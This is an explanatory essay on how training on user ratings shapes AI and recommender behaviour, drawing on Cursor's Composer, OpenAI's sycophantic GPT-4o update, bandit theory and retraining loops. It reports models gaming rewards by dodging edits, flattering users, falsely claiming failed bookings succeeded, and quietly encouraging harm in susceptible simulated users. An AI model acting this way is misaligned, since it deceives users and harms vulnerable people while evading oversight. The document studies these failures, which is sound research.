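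Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. If a question earns 0 here, asking scores higher than editing whenever the edit's expected score is below 0. Cursor wanted some of this behavior, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. With a reward like Tab's, editing would score higher again once an edit was likely enough to be good. But because of a quirk in Composer's reward function, the incentive never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction.

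Cursor hasn't explained the quirk. Edits may have been able to lose points but not gain any, so a question would always have scored at least as well as an edit. Or Cursor may have discarded replies without edits and used the average score of the rest as the baseline. Suppose Composer makes four equally common kinds of edit, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training discourages the two weakest kinds. Once those are gone, the average is 0.8, so training discourages the edits worth 0.7 too. Eventually Composer makes only the safest edits and asks questions the rest of the time.

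Jackson and colleagues noticed the change because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they altered the reward function to stabilise that rate. Their explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic, but outsiders can't check it because Cursor hasn't published either version of the reward function or how often Composer broke its tool calls. A chart shows the editing rate, but Cursor gives no figures in the text. The company also doesn't describe a test of either explanation, such as restoring the old filter to see whether the broken calls came back.

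The company reports results from a live comparison using Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These results are encouraging, but an agent that attempted fewer risky edits could improve on both measures without becoming better at coding. To judge whether that happened, one would also need to know how many edits each version made and how many requests it completed.

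Cursor argues that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. This is a good argument for behaviour that users can see and that the reward registers, but it is weaker here because both of Composer's habits kept the bad result out of the score. Training on users' reactions would not have corrected these habits by itself. A separate measurement, the editing rate, revealed the switch to questions.

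The problem may also grow as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. A single missing score would then cover hours of work instead of one edit.

Such side effects can also arise without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated coding tasks, where the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. The company added rewards to correct these habits and penalties for poor tool calls. It also tests for "eager editing", which means changing code when the user has only asked a question. This test is useful alongside the fix described above, because a reward that penalizes questions too heavily could push an agent to edit too soon.

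### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

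This explanation is about the mean rating. People who rate an agreeable answer tend to rate it well, so training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, even if the number of ratings stays the same. The response rate may also have changed, since flattered users might be more likely to leave a rating. But OpenAI didn't report whether it had, or how it treated unrated answers.

*CharacterFlywheel*, a paper by researchers at Meta, suggests a link between users' habit of clicking thumbs-up at the end of a conversation and the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT. If that is right, GPT-4o's flattery and Meta AI's farewells have a common source. However, OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention the ends of conversations. The company also hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so it is hard to know how much the ratings contributed.

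### Simulated users who always answered

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. The models had already been through ordinary safety training, and at first they behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, they learned to encourage drug use, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views, when the simulated users rewarded this.

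The best-known result comes from the therapy conversations, where the researchers set up only 2% of the users to reward the model for supporting a harmful habit. These users' background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while acting appropriately with almost everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

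The model learned to target susceptible users without being told who they were. In one variant, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another, susceptible users and others opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

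None of this shows influence on the response rate, because the simulated users could not choose whether to give feedback. A second language model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down, and left out the rest, because language models were very bad at following an instruction to give feedback only occasionally. The trained model could therefore affect which conversations got a thumbs-up, but not the shares that got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which were the same in every round.

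If a model can learn from someone's favourite colour whether they will reward bad advice, it is more credible that it might also learn from similar clues whether they are likely to give a rating at all. It could then flatter habitual raters and give everyone else less careful answers. The simulation can't test this, since everyone in it was a habitual rater.

The assistant's behaviour in the booking conversations is closer to avoidance. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, which left them with no failed booking to complain about. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues more generally that a model can raise its average score without improving at anything if it makes users less likely to attempt difficult tasks, for example by suggesting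 easier ones as a follow-up. The model then changes which tasks users bring, even if they still rate every answer.

Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. These improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. The study aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The simulation is convincing for that purpose, although the users were artificial and the researchers accept that some situations were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. The 2% result means that the argument requires only a few real users to resemble the susceptible ones.

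### Habits with more than one possible cause

A model's habit can grow during training on ratings without the ratings causing it. *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes building AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, tested this with emojis. The team suspected that the conversation history contributed to such habits, along with the reward model, which developers often blame. They removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the model was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

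This affects how far each developer's explanation can be trusted. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the three versions differed in training only by one weight, and "bye" became more common as that weight increased. Copying alone would not produce that pattern. Cursor and OpenAI published no such comparison, so their explanations rest on the judgment of the engineers involved. Those engineers had data that outsiders lack, but they were explaining a failure after the fact.

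*CharacterFlywheel* describes models built to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. The developers decided against training directly on users' reactions. They ended up using only the predictions for thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help choose which replies to use as training examples. One reason was the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model based on user traffic scored that version's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but in the live test one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The main reward for the twelfth version came from trained annotators' preferences, so its failure is evidence of over-optimisation in general, not of a model learning to elicit reactions from users.

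Replies that invite another message are similarly ambiguous. In March 2026, TechRadar reported that OpenAI had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as endings that begin "If you want…" or promise the user something surprising. Unlike Meta AI's farewells, these endings keep the conversation open, which would help a model whose score depended on further messages. OpenAI's announcement didn't say what caused them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that "engagement bait" increased when Llama 3.1 8B was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, even though the training didn't use live users' reactions. A developer would see the same endings if annotators simply preferred offers of further help or reward models scored them highly.

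There seems to be no published case of a model learning to ask for a thumbs-up. The Microsoft support assistant asked users whether its answer had solved their problem, but its designers wrote the question. A learned request for ratings would be easy to spot, and a developer might well remove it without reporting it. Subtler habits are more likely to remain. Meta's team noticed a chatbot that said "bye" to people typing gibberish, but the cheerful tone that probably earned most of the extra hearts could easily have passed for an improvement.

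## What do recommender systems show about content that draws more reactions?

Recommender systems choose which songs, films or posts to show each user, and they had to deal with missing ratings long before chatbots did. Users can react only to what the system shows them, so its past choices determine much of the data it learns from. Some items also draw more reactions than others. For example, a provocative political post may get hundreds of comments while a useful lecture gets almost none. These differences can affect what people see, even on a platform that aims only to show them what serves them best.

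### Songs that listeners chose to rate

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The usual methods assumed that ratings were missing at random. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested this assumption on LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service that let listeners rate the current song from one to five. In August and September 2006, they asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random, and compared the results with the ratings that 5,400 of these listeners had chosen to give.

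Ratings of four and five were many times more common among the songs people chose to rate. About 65% of listeners also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

With both sets of ratings, the researchers could estimate how the chance of a rating depends on what the rating would be:

P(rated | score v) = P(rated, and score is v) / P(score is v)

The numerator comes from the ordinary ratings and the denominator from the random songs. From the lowest score to the highest, the estimates were 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5%. The system was therefore 16 times as likely to have a rating for a song the listener loved as for one they hated.

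Most of that gap probably exists because LaunchCast played more of what a listener liked, so people rarely heard songs they hated and had few chances to rate them. When people did hear a song, they were more likely to report rating it if they felt strongly about it: 78% said they "very often" rated songs they hated and 94% songs they loved, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

Using the five probabilities cut the average error in predicting ratings of random songs from 1.21 points to 0.71. To estimate the probabilities, the team needed random-song ratings from only 400 people. But the model did much worse when it had to learn the probabilities along with people's tastes, even with a good starting guess. It tended to treat almost every missing rating as a two. The ordinary ratings alone fit too many explanations, as in the earlier example of the coding and cooking assistant.

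According to *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2012), nearly all earlier work on recommender systems did not model why ratings were missing. One later remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to ratings that were less likely to be observed.

### The interface changes how many reactions arrive

A designer can get more reactions without changing the recommendations. In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) asked people on Amazon's crowdwork site to pick a film from a page that resembled a streaming service. In one version, users could see a film's details by hovering over it, and in another they had to click a button. The researchers counted a click, or a hover of at least two seconds, as a positive reaction.

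Among the 444 people with valid responses, hovering produced more reactions. The average rose 36%, from 3.59 to 4.89, when the page showed each film's title, year, rating and genre, and 48%, from 3.34 to 4.93, when it showed only the poster. The paper gives 27% and 32%, apparently because it divides each increase by the larger average. People browsed about as many films and took about as long to choose in both versions. Films that drew a given kind of reaction were about equally appealing to users in both, so the extra reactions seem to have been as informative as the others.

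Even with the same interface, some items draw more reactions than others, and a learning algorithm has to deal with that somehow.

### Bandits that don't always see the result

*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) studies how an item's tendency to draw reactions affects how often an algorithm shows it. The paper models the platform as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each item is an arm, and showing it to the user pulls that arm. Over T rounds, the algorithm has to try enough arms to learn which is best while mostly pulling the ones that seem good.

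Every pull has a loss, which measures how poorly the item serves the user. The algorithm receives the loss of arm i only with probability f_i, the arm's feedback rate. This is the response rate e for an item that the algorithm can't rewrite. The rates stay fixed, and whether feedback arrives doesn't depend on the size of the loss. The feedback is therefore a fair sample, which makes the problem easier than the one at LaunchCast.

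The usual measure of success is regret, the expected total loss minus the loss from always pulling the best arm. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. Since the losses measure the user's own welfare, the platform's objective is exactly what the user would want. Dai and colleagues add two measures of how an algorithm treats each arm:

APC_i, the arm pull count: the expected number of times the algorithm pulls arm i

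FOC_i, the feedback observation count: the expected number of times it sees feedback from arm i

These are linked by a simple equation, FOC_i = f_i × APC_i. To prove it, let A_t equal 1 if the algorithm pulls arm i in round t and 0 otherwise, and let X_t equal 1 if arm i would return feedback in that round. The algorithm chooses an arm using only what happened in earlier rounds, so A_t and X_t are independent. Therefore

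E[A_t X_t] = E[A_t] × E[X_t] = f_i × E[A_t]

Adding this up over all T rounds gives FOC_i on the left and f_i × APC_i on the right.

If an item's feedback rate doubles and the algorithm keeps showing it just as often, the item gets twice as many reactions. The number of reactions can stay the same only if the algorithm shows the item half as often. That can't happen with the best item, because a no-regret algorithm must eventually show it in almost every round.

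### How the block length affects exposure

Ordinary bandit algorithms are designed to receive a loss after every pull. Dai and colleagues adapt them by dividing the rounds into blocks. Each time the ordinary algorithm picks an arm, the adapted version pulls that arm for a whole block and passes back one of the losses observed in that block. The effect of the feedback rate then depends on the block length.

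All blocks have the same length, B = 3 ln T / f*, where f* is no higher than the lowest feedback rate of any arm. The chance that a block passes with no feedback is at most (1 − f*)^B ≤ e^(−f*B) = 1/T³, so the ordinary algorithm almost always gets a real loss from each block and behaves the same way whatever the feedback rates are. Raising an arm's feedback rate changes its expected number of pulls by at most 1/T.

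**Waiting for feedback.** The algorithm pulls an arm until it observes a loss, then lets the ordinary algorithm pick again. An arm with feedback rate f_i needs 1/f_i pulls on average, so one with a rate of 2% needs 50. The ordinary algorithm gets the same kinds of losses and picks arms in the same way as before, but each pick of a low-feedback arm takes more rounds. If an arm's feedback rate rises, each pick of it takes fewer rounds, and the algorithm pulls it no more often than before. This also leaves time for more picks within the T rounds, so the number of observations from the arm stays the same or rises.

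The algorithm gives longer blocks to arms with higher feedback rates. Each block's length is B × (1 + f_i), where f_i is the arm's feedback rate, so the designer must know these rates in advance. Raising an arm's feedback rate therefore makes the algorithm pull it more often or leaves the number of pulls about the same.

The differences become strict when the ordinary algorithm works by elimination. Active arm elimination compares the arms in phases and permanently drops any arm that is clearly worse than another. If it waits for feedback, it drops an inferior arm after about the same number of observations whatever the feedback rate. Since APC_i = FOC_i / f_i, a lower feedback rate means more pulls before the arm is dropped. With the longer blocks, the algorithm drops the arm in the same phase as before, but a higher feedback rate means more pulls in each phase. The block length therefore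 determines whether a higher feedback rate leads to fewer or more pulls of an inferior arm.

All of these methods keep average regret close to zero in the long run if the ordinary algorithm does. Waiting can multiply the ordinary algorithm's regret by up to 1 divided by the lowest feedback rate, and the guarantees for the other two methods are worse by a further factor that grows with ln T.

Dai and colleagues also adapted EXP3, an algorithm that picks arms at random and gradually favours those with lower losses. In two small test cases that differed only in the losses, raising the feedback rate led to fewer pulls in one and more in the other.

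### A lecture and a political clip

Suppose a platform has two new videos, a lecture and a political clip. Viewers rate the lecture 2% of the time and the clip 10% of the time. The platform needs about 50 ratings of each to tell which is better, and then it stops showing the worse one. The table gives the expected numbers up to that point in a simplified version of each method.

| Method | Lecture: shown / rated | Clip: shown / rated |
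|---|---|---|
| Wait for feedback | 2,500 / 50 | 500 / 50 |
| Equal blocks | 2,500 / 50 | 2,500 / 250 |
| Longer blocks for high-feedback videos | 2,500 / 50 | 2,696 / 270 |

Waiting for feedback gives the lecture five times as much exposure as the clip, although the platform doesn't yet know which is better. The longer blocks give the clip only about 8% more exposure than the lecture (1.10/1.02 ≈ 1.08). Even with the most extreme feedback rates, the longer blocks could not give one video much more than twice the exposure of another.

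Average regret barely reflects any of this. If the lecture is worse by 0.1 per view, showing it 2,500 times adds 250 to total regret. Averaged over a million views, that is 0.00025 per view, and it keeps shrinking as views accumulate. But platforms get new videos every day, so many videos are still in the learning phase at any moment, and the difference in exposure would persist.

A cruder system that scored every unrated view as 0, which is the e·m reward described earlier, would do much more harm. Suppose those who rate the lecture give it 0.9 on average and those who rate the clip give it 0.6. The lecture would average 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 per view and the clip 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. The system would settle on the clip, and users would lose 0.3 per view compared with the lecture for as long as it ran. The methods in the table avoid this by treating unrated views as missing data, but how often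 they show a video can still depend on how readily people rate it.

### An objective that matches the user's welfare is not enough

Dai and colleagues show that how much exposure each kind of content gets depends on how a recommender system learns, as well as on what it optimises. If educational videos draw fewer reactions than political ones, two platforms with the same objective could show different mixtures of the two because they learn in different ways. Correcting the objective would therefore not settle the mixture, though critics often trace the trouble with recommender systems to optimising the wrong thing, such as clicks or time spent.

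Extra exposure for low-feedback items can also do harm. Dai and colleagues give the example of a government choosing which businesses to audit. If an audit of a small firm is less likely to produce a clear answer, perhaps because the firm has no accounting department, an algorithm that waits for clear answers will audit small firms more often.

The theory gives little reason to expect that an algorithm with the right objective will favour content that draws reactions. Only the method with longer blocks was shown to do so consistently, and it seems to have been built to prove that the effect is possible. Dai and colleagues simulated three of the algorithms for 1,000 rounds on each of 100 randomly generated sets of 100 items. All three tended to show items with higher feedback rates less often. The average correlation between an item's feedback rate and how often it was shown was −0.33 for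 two of the algorithms and −0.23 for the third.

One of the three, based on a method called upper confidence bounds, shows why. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's estimated value and recommends the item with the highest total. The bonus shrinks only when feedback arrives, so an item that few people react to keeps a large bonus for longer. These simulations drew feedback rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so feedback was far more common than on most real products.

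In the same simulations, an item's feedback rate had an average correlation of between 0.43 and 0.74 with the number of reactions the algorithm received. A platform that measured popularity by counting reactions would therefore rank high-feedback items near the top, even while its algorithm showed them less often than others. Creators who saw the same counts might conclude that incendiary posts succeed and make more of them.

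### Evidence from Facebook and Twitter

There is evidence from real platforms that content from people similar to the user gets more reactions and higher rankings than the user's stated preferences would justify. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Automating Automaticity* that this happens because people think less when they choose quickly, so biases they don't endorse have more influence. An algorithm trained on those choices then learns the biases.

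In a laboratory test of this idea, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone from their own group. For participants in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points. When the researchers trained two algorithms to rank the films, the one trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places higher than others, and the one trained on unhurried choices placed them about 1 place higher.

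Ranking can turn a small difference in reactions into a large difference in exposure. An algorithm that sorts by predicted clicks puts the item more likely to be clicked first, even if the difference is tiny. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the names had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. The algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher after training on hurried choices and 1.9 places higher after training on unhurried ones. This result is weaker than it looks, because an algorithm can pick up a chance pattern in its training data and apply it consistently to everyone.

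The researchers also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and looked at the first 60 items in their News Feed. For each post from a person, they said how much they wanted to see it. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In India, where the team compared Hindu and Muslim users, the gap was 1.11 places. The team detected no gap in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends, where users say they choose more carefully.

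For 104 of the American users, the team also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to. If the first ten posts Facebook showed them were typical of what they saw, own-group posts were about one and a half times as likely as others to draw a reaction.

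Dai and colleagues cite this research to support their framework, but it doesn't test their main claim. The laboratory algorithms ranked films by how likely people were to choose them, and News Feed may also have ranked posts by predicted reactions. If so, the problem was the objective itself, as with the crude system that scored silence as 0. Outsiders can't see Facebook's algorithm, and the two Facebook features differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose.

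Agan and colleagues also found signs of a feedback loop. In a third laboratory experiment, people chose more own-group recommendations from a list ranked by an algorithm trained on hurried choices than from a list in random order. A new algorithm trained on their choices would learn from more biased data.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) more directly compares what draws reactions with what people value. It compared tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with those in a timeline that put the newest first. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Users were slightly more interested in seeing tweets like the algorithm's overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the ones in the newest-first timeline (by 0.18). Because the study compared whole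 timelines, it can't separate the effect of how often people react from the effect of which reactions they give.

A feed can show a skewed selection even to users who give it no feedback. *Biases in the Facebook News Feed* (2018), an audit around the Italian elections, found that the feed reinforced the political leaning users had signalled by liking pages, and that a neutral user who had liked no pages still saw a noticeably skewed selection.

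### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

A recommender chooses among items that other people made, whereas a language model writes its own. In the bandit model, each item has a fixed feedback rate, so an algorithm can get more reactions only by showing different items. Meta's chatbot could get more reactions by adding a goodbye to an otherwise identical reply.

Even if every possible reply counts as a separate arm with its own response rate, a language model differs from the bandit algorithms described here. They learn about each arm separately, while a language model writes all its replies with the same parameters. Training that makes goodbyes more likely in conversations where they attract hearts can therefore also make the model say goodbye to someone who has just said hello. Many real recommenders generalise across items too, but they can't create an item that combines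 the substance of the lecture with the provocations of the clip.

Content creators are a closer match for a chatbot trained on ratings, though the chatbot needs no intent. Dai and colleagues point out that creators can make a title or thumbnail more tempting without improving the video, which helps them if the platform shows high-feedback items more. They also mention earlier research on clickbait in which creators choose their own feedback rates to be shown more often.

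The tendency to favour low-feedback items probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. It arises because the algorithm keeps showing an item until someone reacts, or keeps giving it a bonus for uncertainty. A chatbot usually gives a particular reply to one user once, and doesn't send it again to collect a rating if that user doesn't react. The crude system that scores no reaction as 0 is a better model of Meta's training on hearts, and it strongly favours whatever draws reactions.

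The bandit model also assumes that feedback is a fair sample of how users feel about an item. A chatbot's wording can undermine this assumption, as in the earlier example of an apology that made displeased users less likely to complain. Showing such a reply to more people would make the estimate of its average rating more precise, but the estimate would still be too high. Over time, either kind of system may also change which users come back and what they ask for, an effect known as auto-induced distributional shift.

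## What happens when a model is retrained on the ratings it drew?

Developers often train on ratings more than once. Cursor, for example, keeps retraining its Composer agent on users' reactions to the latest version. Each version therefore affects the data that trains the next, and a small difference in how often users rate two kinds of output can grow from release to release.

### Models that change their own data

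Most machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but the theory of performative prediction does not. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges higher interest to borrowers who seem risky, they become more likely to default.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), z for a piece of data, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, which measures how badly the model does on z. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

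PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all possible models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

In a simplified version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, someone forecasts the chance that a coin lands heads, and the forecast affects the coin. If the forecast is q, the true chance is 0.6 + 0.2q. A forecast of 50% makes the true chance 70%. Retraining changes the forecast to 70%, which makes the true chance 74%. Retraining again changes the forecast to 74%, which makes the true chance 74.8%. With more retraining, the forecast settles at 75%, where it is exactly right.

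However, a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error than one of 75% (0.183 against 0.188). It is less accurate, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but it makes the coin more predictable.

In their 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing the loss learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower. Plain retraining involves only learning. It stops at 75% because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the model's forecasts change the coin.

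### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε, the sensitivity: how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of data moves by at most εd. (This is unrelated to the response rate, e.)

γ, the strong convexity: the minimum curvature of the loss. As a function of the parameters, the loss must be shaped like a bowl that is at least this steep, with one lowest point.

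β, the smoothness: how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

The condition works because it makes retraining bring any two deployed models closer together. If their parameters are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature γ, that difference moves the lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold, and every starting point leads to the same stable model.

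Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Large language models don't meet these conditions. Strong convexity fails because a neural network has many equally good settings. For example, swapping two of its internal units changes the parameters but not the behaviour. Smoothness is doubtful because later layers can greatly magnify a small change in an early one. Nobody knows ε for a deployed chatbot, and its definition suits chatbots poorly, since users react to what a model writes and never see its parameters. The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but users remember earlier versions and may judge a new one against them.

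Researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes results for losses that are smooth but not bowl-shaped. For these losses, retraining reaches a model that further small adjustments would barely improve, which is a weaker guarantee than stability. Another result requires the loss to be convex in the model's outputs instead of its parameters, which is much easier for a neural network to satisfy. Other results allow the data to depend on the past or the shares of different user groups to change.

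There is much less evidence about real distribution maps. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built one by deploying a series of real models and recording the data each produced. They point out that this would be slow and expensive, and would cover only the models someone had tried. A company that releases a new model every few hours could do it more easily than most, but its records would still mix the model's effects with those of everything else that changed between releases.

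More ratings might not solve the problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what a developer can infer about all potential users from a sample of existing ones when both groups react to the model. The more the model changes the sample, the weaker the guarantees on that inference become. In the worst case, which they call an "empirical echo chamber," the sample behaves as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite.

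They illustrate this with German records on 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 3% of whom changed in at least one recorded respect within two weeks. They calculated that a retrained model's loss could be at most 0.30 higher on the original population than on its training data. The limited size of the sample accounted for 0.01 of that, and the 3% who had changed accounted for the other 0.29. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of 0.69. The 0.30 is a worst-case bound that assumes strong convexity, so the figures don't apply to chatbots. But a chatbot developer can probably also collect enough ratings to make random error negligible and still know little about people outside the sample.

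### A style that users rate three times as often

The simplest way to train on ratings is to keep the outputs that users liked and train the next version to imitate them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the JourneyDB dataset as an example of such outputs. The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures to choose from, and JourneyDB contains the ones they asked to enlarge.

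Suppose a chatbot writes half its replies in a plain style and half with a warm farewell. The two styles are equally good, and users who rate them like them equally, but users rate the farewell style three times as often. The liked replies then contain three farewells for every plain reply, so a model retrained to imitate them uses the farewell 75% of the time. In the next round the odds triple from 3:1 to 9:1, and the farewell's share rises to 90%. After three rounds it is 96%.

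In general, each round multiplies a style's share by its chance of getting a favourable rating, then rescales the shares so they add up to one. If a thumbs-up scores 1 and a thumbs-down 0, that chance is e·m. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of the same form for users who pick their favourite from several outputs. Its model doesn't include silence, but the arithmetic is the same if we replace the chance of being picked with e·m.

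| Share of replies with a farewell | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good styles | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Equally good, farewell rare at first | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% |
| Farewell style worse (60% of raters like it, against 90%) | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| Equally good, half the training data always from the original mix | 50% | 63% | 67% | 68% | 68% |

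The farewell style comes to dominate even when it is clearly worse. In the third row, its response rate is three times the other style's and its mean rating is two-thirds as high, so its odds still double every round.

A model that always says goodbye is stable, as is one that never does, because retraining either model on its own liked replies changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees a single stable model when its conditions hold, so this example must break at least one of them. Near a farewell rate of 100%, retraining shrinks any gap from that rate to about a third of its size, but near 0% it triples the gap. The model that never says goodbye is therefore stable only until a first farewell gets a favourable rating.

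Both models are also performatively optimal under the usual imitation loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to each reply in its training data. A model with only one style predicts the style of its own liked replies perfectly. So neither stability nor this kind of optimality is evidence that the replies are good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data from a stable model never provide evidence against it.

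Repeated imitation has much the same effect as reinforcement learning. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, when users choose from very many candidates, t rounds of imitation give the same model as reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model, so the penalty weakens with each round. In the farewell example, each style's share after t rounds is proportional to its original share times (e·m)^t, which is what reinforcement learning would give if the reward were the logarithm of e·m. A developer who only ever fine-tunes on liked replies can therefore end up optimising the response rate without choosing a reward.

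How far this goes in practice depends on how the model is trained. In Meta's experiment, the larger weight on hearts nearly quadrupled the share of replies containing "bye", about what two rounds of doubling would do. The push towards farewells doesn't build up over further rounds if the developer starts each one from the same original model and applies the same penalty for moving away from it.

Data from another source also limits the growth. In the last row of the table, half of every training set comes from the original even mix of styles, and the farewell's share settles at 68%. If the original mix supplied only a tenth of the data, the share would settle at 93%.

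### When users' tastes change too

The farewell example assumes that users' responses to each style stay the same. Wei and colleagues instead let users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. A style's early lead can then decide the outcome, because users come to prefer the style they see more often.

In one experiment, simulated users chose among pictures from an image generator that drew ten kinds of object, and the generator was retrained on their choices. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. But when real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the shares of all ten kinds stayed close to equal, whichever preference the users started with.

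With the settings Wei and colleagues used, their theorem guarantees this kind of stability only if users' choices supply no more than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiment worked with 10%. The researchers acknowledge that the constants in their proof are worst-case values, so the theorem shows that enough outside data can stabilise training, but not how much a developer needs.

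People could also tire of a habit, enjoying a chatbot's first few farewells and ignoring the hundredth. If farewells no longer raised the response rate once they appeared in 60% of replies, their share would stop growing there. This is plausible because MacGlashan and colleagues found that the scores people give depend on what they have come to expect. But this effect would not limit a habit that users never notice, such as a slightly more cheerful tone.

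### Ratings from the users who stayed

Dissatisfied users sometimes leave and stop giving ratings. The Apple study *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how an unhelpful answer from a smartphone assistant affects whether people come back. The researchers sampled about 14,000 users and had human reviewers judge one exchange from each. They then compared users who had received a helpful answer with those who had received an unhelpful one, weighting them to make the two groups similar.

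After about 24 hours, users who had received an unhelpful answer were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned. This was the peak gap, and it was no longer statistically significant after about a week. The study was observational, so some of the gap may reflect unrecorded differences between the users or their requests.

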